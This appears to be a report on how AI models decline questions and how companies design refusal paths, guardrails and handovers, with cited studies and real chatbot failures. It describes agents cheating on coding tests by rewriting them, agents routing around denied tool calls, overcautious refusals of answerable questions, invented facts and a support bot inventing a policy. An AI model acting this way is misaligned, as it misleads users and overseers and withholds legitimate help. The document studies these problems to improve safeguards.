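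Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers want good benchmark results, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, though possibly less than it gives an answer containing a made-up detail. If a wrong answer loses no points, t is 0 and the best policy is to answer every question, since even a random guess at a calendar date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

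Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search fails.

The part about benchmarks is an argument from incentives, supported by a small survey, and doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from grading. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate does suggest that a developer can train away most of the guessing. A developer could try this by putting the rule into training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model whose prompts state how much "I don't know" earns, from 0.2 to 0.8 points. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below that reward.

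### Experiments with unanswerable questions

The question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 35,000 questions like this from 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* and tested 20 models on them. Some questions lacked a necessary fact, had an unclear intention or rested on a false premise. Others had an answer that was unknown, had changed since the model's training or depended on personal opinion. A reply counted as declining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

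Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining unanswerable questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this, even in mathematics and science. It reduced the share they declined by an average of 24% across two reasoning models, each compared with the model its developers had started from. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact and calculated with it.

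Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that such models recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. A guardrail could search the reasoning for doubts, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted those doubts as declining, the judge also marked more questions as declined that the model should have answered. A system prompt that listed the situations in which to decline worked better, with little increase in unnecessary declines.

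RefusalBench tests whether a model can also identify what is wrong with a question or its supplied passage. It starts with 100 questions that every leading model in the study answered correctly from the passage, then uses language models to introduce a flaw into the question or the passage. In one type of flaw, the passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. In another, the question asks for a city's average income when the passage contains only two people's salaries. The mildest flaws should not prevent an answer, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. For the rest, a refusal counts as correct only if it gives the right reason.

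The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did this in 73.0% of cases. In a second test, which used several documents per question, it scored 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. Part of the shortfall came from models giving the wrong reason, since they tended to report missing information whatever the flaw was. An assistant that does this will tell an employee that it can't find the paternity policy when the real problem is that two versions conflict, and nobody will fix the conflict.

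GPT-4o tended to refuse too often rather than guess. It missed only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found that models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more unnecessary ones. They note that the flaws in real documents are messier than the ones they constructed.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models. The distinction between noticing a problem and identifying it is still useful to a company testing its own assistant.

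### Sufficient and insufficient documents

An assistant that searches documents should detect when they don't contain the answer, but giving a model documents can make it less likely to decline a question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues compared how often models declined questions with and without retrieved passages.

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
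| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this fall is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

To separate the two situations, the researchers needed an automatic test of whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. They labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, deliberately including passages that mentioned the right person or thing without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with their labels 93% of the time. The small sample gives that figure a margin of error of about five percentage points.

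Declining every question whose passages the test labelled insufficient would have lost many right answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some answers in training, and they had an even chance on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical model that predicted errors. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were right by up to 2–10%, depending on the language model, though in one case the label added nothing.

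A benefits assistant has less reason to answer when the passages are insufficient. A model may remember who starred in a film, but it can't have learned an internal leave policy from public text. If it still gives the right number of weeks, it has probably guessed from what companies usually offer. Declining whenever the passages are insufficient is a sensible rule for questions about the company's own policies.

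The type of search affects how well an agent can recognize that the information it needs is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this by removing the passages that contained the answers to 400 questions in each of three datasets. An agent that used a conventional mix of search methods refused 76.7% of the questions and gave unsupported wrong answers to 12.8%. With a search based on exact words and logical conditions, it refused 82.8% and gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3%. The suggested explanation is that an exact search returns nothing when the words are absent, while a search by meaning always returns something similar.

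Another option is to train the model on examples where the passages are insufficient. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking assistant whose training data included 17,795 cases, drawn from real conversations, in which the passages were on topic but incomplete and the correct reply was "I don't know". When Joren and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" on some of their examples, the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. A company that buys a model trained this way should still test it on its own documents.

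### Current models that decline too much

Some of the newest models decline readily, but not always when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models questions about Arctic science with a set of possible answers and the chance to decline. With the right answer among the options, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Declined although the right answer was there |
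|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A model that knew the subject should have declined far more often, but the rates rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra's rate hardly depended on whether the question had a right option, so a high rate of declining is poor evidence that a model can recognise an unanswerable question. Astra's 63% isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to decline.

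*EarthRecord* (2026) found that agents were better at detecting such questions but had a different problem. It tested agents on questions about four decades of satellite images, including 12 that the available evidence couldn't answer. Each agent tried every question three times, for a total of 36 runs per agent on those 12. The last column covers questions that depended on recognising something in the images, where declining counted as wrong.

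| Model | Declined when evidence was insufficient | Declined recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came close to what a deployer wants, while Gemini 3 Flash almost always answered. Astra declined every unanswerable question but also gave up on many others, typically after two tool calls and mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, but at least 12 of them were clearly answerable, since Opus answered those 12 correctly every time.

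The benefits assistant could make the same mistake if it searches once for "implants" and replies that the documents don't cover dental implants, when the policy uses the term "tooth replacement". A guardrail can reduce this risk by checking the tool log before the assistant declines because the sources don't contain an answer. It can confirm that the assistant has tried at least two differently worded searches and opened the most relevant document.

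### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

An agent can also cause harm before it recognises that it should decline a request. Suppose a user asks a travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then finds that no suitable seat exists. Its final message, that it can't complete the request, reads like a proper refusal even though the user no longer has a flight.

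*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents decline when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and decline the other, and the two differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the data. The reasons to decline include missing details, conflicting instructions, a tool that fails and contradictory evidence. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. Where the task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the scoring also checks the log to confirm that the agent held back.

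The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions of a task correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. An agent that handled 77% of each version correctly, with independent errors, would score about the same as Gemini. The test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not the generation after them, and each model tried each task only once. How well a model completed tasks only weakly predicted how well it declined them, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be better at declining.

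In 37% of the pairs, the reason to decline appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. A check on the user's message can't detect these cases, and a check on each tool call may not either, because cancelling the flight was part of the request. The order of the calls matters more than any single call. Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, verify a condition or change something. A deployer can base a fixed rule on this division. For example, when an employee asks the benefits assistant to replace her bank details, the software can block deletion of the old account until the assistant has verified the new one.

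## Defined refusal paths and generic refusals

The company has to decide what the employee sees and what happens to her request when a detector flags a question that the benefits assistant shouldn't answer. A generic refusal is one fixed message, such as "I can't help with that", used whatever the reason for declining. A defined refusal path is a procedure that the company sets in advance for one kind of declined request.

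### The parts of a refusal path

A complete path has seven parts:

- Trigger: the detector result that starts the path, such as a sufficiency test that finds no answer in the retrieved passages.
- Reason code: a short fixed label that software can count and route.
- Message: the text the employee reads.
- Next step: something she can do now, with the name, link or deadline she needs.
- Handover: who receives the conversation, if anyone, and which details go with it.
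- Log entry: what the system records about the request and its outcome.
- Owner: the person who reads those entries and can change the path.

A generic refusal has only a trigger and a message. If an assistant gives 300 generic refusals in a month, nobody can tell from the count whether to fix the documents, the access rights or the filter.

The table sets out three paths for the benefits assistant. With a generic refusal, all three employees would read "I can't help with that."

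| | Documents don't cover it | User not entitled | Decision reserved for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Does the plan pay for fertility treatment abroad?" | "What does Priya earn?" | "Can you approve my leave for August?" |
| Generic message | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." |
| Trigger | No answer in the passages after two differently worded searches | The employee number in the planned database call isn't the user's own | The model plans a call to the approval tool, which a fixed rule denies |
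| Reason code | NOT_IN_DOCUMENTS | NOT_ENTITLED | RESERVED_FOR_MANAGER |
| Message | "I couldn't find anything about fertility treatment abroad in the plan documents, so I don't know whether the plan pays for it. Please check before you book." | "I can only show you your own pay." | "Your manager has to approve leave. You have 11 days left, and I can send the request now." |
| Next step | Send the question to the benefits team, which replies within two working days | See her own pay or the published salary bands | Confirm the dates |
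| Handover | To the benefits team, if she agrees: the question, her plan, the searches tried | None | To her manager: the dates and the remaining balance, but not the reason for the leave |
| Log entry | Reason code, search terms, the team's eventual answer | Who asked, whose record, when; no salary | Request number, time sent, the manager's decision |
| Owner | Editor of the plan documents | Data protection officer | Head of leave policy |

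The message about fertility treatment makes clear that the agent doesn't know whether the plan covers it. An employee who reads only "I can't help with that" could conclude that the plan excludes the treatment and pay for it herself. The agent needs her agreement before handing the question over because it concerns her health, and she may prefer to phone the insurer.

The path for Priya's salary has no handover to a person because payroll staff should give the same answer. In the leave path, the assistant can't make the decision, but it can check the balance, fill in the request and send it, which is most of what the employee wanted.

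### What existing products offer

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Mission 06*, a Microsoft training exercise, describes three ways such an agent can fail to answer, and each looks quite different to the user.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | A prompt or reply that breaks a safety policy | A "ContentFiltered" error, and no answer |
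| Fallback for unknown requests | No topic, tool or source that fits the message | A request to rephrase, and eventually a person |
| The agent's instructions | A limit the builder wrote, such as a forbidden subject | A polite refusal, sometimes to a question that seems valid |

The builder can replace the moderation error with a message. Microsoft's default is "I can't help with that. Is there something else I can help with?" and it suggests a custom version that begins "I need to keep our conversation focused on appropriate business topics." Both are generic refusals, though the custom version sounds more considered. If the filter wrongly blocked a question about cover after a suicide attempt, the custom message would imply that the employee's question was inappropriate, and she would still not know whom to ask.

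The fallback comes closer to a defined path. According to Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic*, it asks the user to rephrase at most twice and then starts a topic called Escalate, which transfers the user to a person. A variable stores the message that the agent couldn't match to a topic, so the builder can pass it on. But rephrasing helps only if the agent misunderstood the question. An employee who asks about fertility treatment abroad, which the documents don't cover, might have to word her question three times before reaching a person. In Teams, where many companies would deploy such an assistant, the builder has to create the fallback topic because there is no default one.

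Microsoft also acknowledges that Copilot Studio can't show different fallback messages when an agent times out and when it can't find the information. A user should try again in a minute after a timeout, but ask somebody else if the agent can't find the information. The suggested workaround doesn't solve this because it sets timeout rules for customers who stop replying, while the complaint was about agents that take too long.

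Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has a single preset message for blocked prompts, so an employee who types a slur sees the same text as one who types her account number, unless the company's own software replaces it.

Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the builder chooses an outcome for each guardrail: an exact message, a transfer to another agent, or a response that the model generates from instructions. The other agent appears to be an AI, so a handover to a person would need further work.

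Workato's *Guardrails* explains that the automation company writes a different fixed message for each kind of guardrail. For personal data the message is "Your message contains sensitive personal information. Please remove personal details and try again." This gives a reason and a next step, but the advice can be wrong. Workato detects bank account numbers by default once personal data detection is on. If the benefits assistant ran on Workato in blocking mode, an employee who wanted her salary paid into a new account would have to remove the account number that her request needs. Workato also records the reason for each rejection in a debug trace, so a company could count the reasons and find such cases.

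None of these products supplies an owner, and a builder has to add most of the next steps and handovers.

### An alternative to guessing

Two separate arguments support the claim that a defined path matters more than a generic refusal. The agent may guess less if it has an acceptable way to stop, and the user may get what she needs by another route. A path could succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by preventing guesses while annoying users.

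Some of the clearest evidence about agents comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered coding tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests. The instructions already told agents to stop and point out flawed tests, yet GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. When agents were also allowed to submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

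Without the exit, the agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and received a report of failed tests after each submission. An instruction to stop was of limited use when the software around the model could not register that it had stopped. A benefits assistant has a similar problem if its software requires an answer to every question.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) compared an undefined exit with a defined one. The study ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which a well-meaning user leaves out something important. In one version, the agent had no explicit option to quit. In another, it could choose to quit at any time. The third listed four situations in which it had to quit, such as needing more information to act safely. A language model rated the safety and helpfulness of each run from 0 to 3.

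| Model | Safety, no exit | Safety, undefined exit | Safety, stated conditions | Tasks quit, stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 25% |

Stating the conditions more than doubled the average gain in safety, from 0.17 to 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The gain came mostly from the commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, even when given the conditions, so a company that uses a small open model can't rely on instructions alone.

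The version of the exit with stated conditions also told agents that quitting was their responsibility, so some of its advantage over the other version may come from firmer wording. The tasks were designed to tempt agents into mistakes, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an agent would abandon a task it should have finished. Even on these tasks, GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

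Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and tested only the trigger and the exit. They are good evidence for the argument about guessing, but no user read the agents' messages and no colleague took over the tasks.

### Acting, asking and refusing

A guardrail that can only allow or block an action has no good option when the action is harmless but needs confirmation. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small guard model to choose between executing a tool call, asking a person and refusing. Their list of 14 reasons includes five for asking. A payment may lack an amount, or two files may have the same name. Another reason is an "authorization gap", such as a second-hand approval, as when an employee tells the benefits assistant "my manager already said yes".

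The guard assigns a probability to each decision: p_E for executing, p_A for asking and p_R for refusing. It refuses if p_R is at least as large as both of the others. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the call if q is at least as large as a threshold, τ. If q is smaller, it asks.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for executing, 0.35 for asking and 0.20 for refusing. Then q = 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35) ≈ 0.56. The best balance of errors came at τ = 0.38 for a ticketing system and at τ = 0.78 for a password manager, so the guard would execute this call in the ticketing system and ask about it in the password manager. A deployer can change τ to make the guard ask more or less often, but not to turn a refusal into an action.

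On 1,436 test steps, Safety Sentry chose correctly 91.0% of the time. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, managed 72.7%.

| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Refused when it should have refused | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on examples labelled with the same list of reasons as the test. Its accuracy was 85.4%, against 80.8% for Opus, on an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

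This result supports separate paths for asking and refusing, since a fairly small model can tell the two apart. It provides little evidence about whether users benefit, because the tests compared decisions with labels and no employee had to answer the guard's questions.

### A way forward for the user

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wester and colleagues, in which users often found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

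Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this on requests that could be harmful, depending on the user's motive. They gave 480 people in the United States invented motives, some innocent and some malicious, and collected 3,840 ratings of replies in five styles:

- Direct refusal: a short refusal without a reason.
- Explanation: a refusal with a reason.
- Redirection: a refusal with an offer of related information.
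- Partial compliance: general information without usable details, and without any statement that the model is refusing.
- Full compliance: a complete answer.

Participants preferred full compliance whatever their motive. Direct refusal did worst, and partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much. Explanation and redirection fell between those two, with explanation doing slightly better than redirection.

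A benefits assistant shouldn't adopt a style of refusal just because it was the most popular. Partial compliance in this experiment was deliberately vague and appeared cooperative. If an employee asks about fertility treatment abroad and receives two pleasant paragraphs about fertility cover in general, she may not notice that the assistant hasn't answered her question. Redirection is closer to a defined refusal path, but it offered only related information. None of the styles gave users a way to get what they had asked for, such as a referral to someone with the authority to provide it.

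Questions that a system declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer are closer to the benefits assistant's work. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each saw 18 general questions with a mix of correct answers, invented answers and, for most groups, refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

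| Average satisfaction with refusals | 2 refusals in 18 questions | 4 refusals in 18 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Seeing the system refuse also did not make people rate its other answers as more accurate.

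These findings suggest that even a well-explained refusal may not please people, but the participants had nothing at stake. An employee who books treatment because of an invented answer may be satisfied at first but furious when the bill arrives. A company that judges its assistant by ratings collected right after each reply would therefore reward guessing. It would do better to check a few weeks later whether the employee got a correct answer from anyone.

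Each reason in this experiment was also a single clause and gave no next step. Nahar and colleagues suggest clearer next steps as one way to help people who dislike uncertainty, but they did not test them.

When a refusal offers no next step, users have to find one themselves. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to say why it was qualified for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline, then a sample answer. Other students who got such refusals did not reword their requests. An offer to draft the answer would have saved the first student two turns and might have kept some of the others from giving up.

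OpenAI has built such offers into training. Under its older method, a model learned either to comply or to refuse. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and rewards the product:

r = h × s.

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative might get 0.6. These scores are invented, but the formula gives a higher reward to the more helpful of two equally safe replies.

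*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that differed only in whether they had safe-completion training. Human reviewers read pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%.

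OpenAI ran this test on its own method, but the human ratings are more convincing than the automatic ones, because the automatic scale by definition gave a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score. A model that refused less flatly was therefore bound to score higher. The result supports the argument about users for requests that could cause harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar aim without retraining, by adjusting the model's internal activity so that the model still refuses but adds an explanation and alternatives.

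The argument about users has weaker support than the argument about guessing. Giving reasons and alternatives improved people's ratings in most of these experiments, but none tested a complete refusal path with a handover to a person.

### What the agent should learn from a denied tool call

When a guardrail denies a tool call, both the user and the agent need a message. Sankar and colleagues found that agents repeated fewer forbidden calls when they received corrective feedback instead of a bare denial. In Ray's tests, some blocked agents tried a different route and ran into another attack. A useful message therefore has to explain the denial and rule out the obvious alternative routes.

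Suppose the benefits assistant tries to open Priya's record for a colleague and receives only "Error: request failed". This looks like a technical fault, so the model may try again, or search the shared drive for a list of salaries. The guardrail could return this instead:

- Status: denied by policy; the database is working normally.
- Reason code: NOT_ENTITLED.
- Retry: no, and don't look for the same information elsewhere.
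- Still allowed: the user's own pay and the published salary bands.
- Message for the user: "I can only show you your own pay."

The retry field depends on the reason. If the assistant tried to change an employee's bank details without an account number, the field could read "yes, after asking her for the number". After a timeout, it could read "yes, once, after ten seconds".

The denial message should leave out anything the user isn't allowed to know, because the model could repeat it. For example, if the user is Priya's colleague, "Priya's record is restricted during her disciplinary case" would explain the denial to the agent, but the agent might then reveal the case to the colleague.

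Workato already does something similar for personal data. In blocking mode, its guardrail withholds the data and sends the model context about the error, which the model can use to write a friendlier refusal. Safety Sentry returns a reason with each decision, and also a question when it needs to ask a person. Producing this extra text takes longer, and Chen and colleagues measured 1.57 seconds per step for Safety Sentry, against 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard, which returns only a verdict.

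The model may still ignore the message, so the guardrail has to check the next call just as strictly. It should also limit the number of attempts. In Zhong and colleagues' coding experiment, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. After two denials for the same reason, the software could end the attempt itself and start the refusal path.

### Objections to defined paths

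Giving a specific reason for a refusal can reveal what the refusal is meant to protect. Office365ITPros tested Copilot with an invented project called Project Bunny. If Project Bunny had been a real plan to close the Leeds office, Copilot's refusal to disclose the content would have confirmed that the project existed.

The company can deal with this by keeping the exact reason in the log and giving users the same message for a forbidden record and a nonexistent one. The agent can reply "I can only show you your own pay" whether the user asks about Priya or about somebody who never worked there. A tester can check this by asking about a restricted file and an invented one and comparing the replies. The drawback is that an employee mistakenly denied access can't tell what went wrong. A reference number in the message lets support staff look up the reason.

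Vague messages also make sense for suspected attacks, because a precise explanation would help an attacker adjust the next attempt. In these cases, Workato tells users only that it can't process the request and that they should try rephrasing it.

Another objection is that nobody can write a path for every case. On the unfamiliar email service, for example, Safety Sentry stopped to ask about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed, roughly three times its usual rate. A company needs a general path for everything else, with an honest message ("I'm not able to answer this, and I'm not sure why"), a handover and an owner. Microsoft recommends tracking the messages that reach Copilot Studio's fallback and using them to improve existing topics or create new ones, so that unforeseen cases get defined paths. It also suggests connecting the fallback to a generative model so that the agent can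 handle more questions, but this replaces refusals with guesses unless the model has the right documents and is also allowed to decline.

The general path is also the right choice when the detector's confidence in the reason is low. A wrong reason code sends the problem to the wrong owner, and Muhamed and colleagues found that models often give the wrong reason for refusing.

Handovers take staff time. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a month and declines 4% of them. If half of those go to the benefits team and each takes six minutes, the team spends 200 × 6 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a month. The team would do some of this work anyway, because employees who get a generic refusal may email the team themselves, without the context that a handover would include. If the log shows that 60 of the 200 questions concern fertility treatment abroad, adding a sentence about it to the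 plan documents could save up to six hours a month.

Requests for confirmation are harder to justify. An agent that makes 20,000 harmless tool calls a month would trigger about 1,000 unnecessary requests at Safety Sentry's usual rate. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions train people to approve requests without reading them. The company should therefore reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing bank details.

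The last objection is that a capable model may not need a script, since the safe-completion results suggest that developers can train models to refuse politely, explain why and offer alternatives. Newer models may do this better than those in the experiments. But good wording can't supply facts the model doesn't have, such as which team handles overseas treatment or how soon that team replies. A model may also write "I've passed your question to the benefits team" when it has no tool for doing so, leaving the employee waiting for a reply from a team that never received the question.

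The company can have its software control the trigger, the contact details, the handover and the log, while the model adapts the wording to the conversation. Google's option to generate a response from instructions allows such adaptation. The software should hold back any sentence that promises a handover until the handover has succeeded. For questions about Priya's salary, a fixed text is safer, because a model that writes a new refusal each time might explain that it can't discuss executive pay.

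## Cases where an agent answered and should have declined

The wrong answers in the experiments so far harmed nobody, because the users and customers were invented. Five systems that real organisations built for the public or paying customers have also given confident wrong answers, and the consequences ranged from a delayed launch to a legal claim.

Content filters and DLP would have let all of these answers through, because a refund deadline, a login rule or a tax rule is neither harmful nor protected. Only checks that compare an answer with documents or rules would have had a chance of catching them. Their likely results are mostly inference, because the British government is the only one of the five deployers that has published a detailed account of its checks.

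### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel.

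Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

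In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot is part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.

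The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that costs someone money when they reasonably rely on it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should also use "apparent authority", an existing principle that holds a business to what its representative seemed entitled to offer. The difference would matter if a chatbot offered a customer an 80% discount and the company withdrew it before she paid. She would have lost little by relying on the offer, but under apparent authority she might be able to insist on the discount.

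Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether such terms could work as a defence.

The tribunal's decision does not establish that a language model wrote the reply, though the case often appears in lists of AI hallucinations. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have used scripted replies, in which case an employee could have written the wrong deadline that it displayed.

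If a language model wrote the reply from the linked page, a groundedness check could have found that the reply plainly contradicted the page. But if the reply was a script, a check that used the script as its source would have passed it. A fixed rule that no bereavement refund is available after travel would have caught the error in either case.

Without refusing the whole question, Air Canada's chatbot could have explained that bereavement fares exist, quoted the airline's refund terms word for word and offered to connect Moffatt to an employee before any booking. Moffatt telephoned the airline that day and learned the approximate fare, but there is no evidence that the employee discussed applying after travel. An employee who could see the chatbot's reply could have corrected it.

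### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023 as part of its MyCity project. Reporters from two news organisations tested it in early 2024. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, in the tests it told business owners that they could legally take a share of their workers' tips, and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. Both practices are illegal in New York.

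New York City kept its chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press, 2024). Officials knew the risk. Kevin D. Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case during a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024).

THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes a new notice that called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to double-check its information and not to treat its responses as legal advice. Such a notice is a poor substitute for declining because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it gives an employer no particular reason to doubt the answer about tips. A shopkeeper who checked every answer against the official pages would also gain little from the chatbot.

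In early 2026, the New York City Comptroller (2026), who audits the city's agencies, concluded that the chatbot "appears to be unable to provide accurate or consistent information". By then Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor that January, had decided to end it, giving the budget as a reason and putting the cost at around half a million dollars. On 30 January, 22 months after the errors became public, The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had no date yet for taking it down. VICE describes it as discontinued.

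The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, but we can't tell from that which guardrails the city had turned on or what the search returned for these questions. The search may have found the rule on tips and the model misread it, which a groundedness check might have caught. Or the search may have found nothing relevant and the model made up an answer, which a sufficiency test is meant to prevent. In either case, the city could have written fixed rules for the most common legal questions, since its own agencies enforce many of these laws.

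Business owners tend to ask such a chatbot whether they are allowed to do something. A wrong "yes" does more harm than a wrong "no", because it may lead an employer to break the law and take wages from her staff, rather than just forgo some money. The agent should therefore require stronger evidence to answer "yes" than to answer "no". If no retrieved rule clearly permits the practice, a suitable refusal path would show the relevant rule, name the agency that enforces it and offer to send that agency the question.

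### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, an AI system answering customer support emails for Cursor, an AI-powered program for writing code, cited a policy that did not exist. Some users were being logged out when they switched to another computer, and one of them asked support why. The system's reply, signed "Sam", said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quotes it.

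The user posted about the exchange on Hacker News and Reddit, where many of Cursor's customers would see it. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of cancelled subscriptions, though nobody has published a number. Cursor cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, he confirmed that the policy didn't exist and blamed the logouts on a fault in how the software managed sessions. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails.

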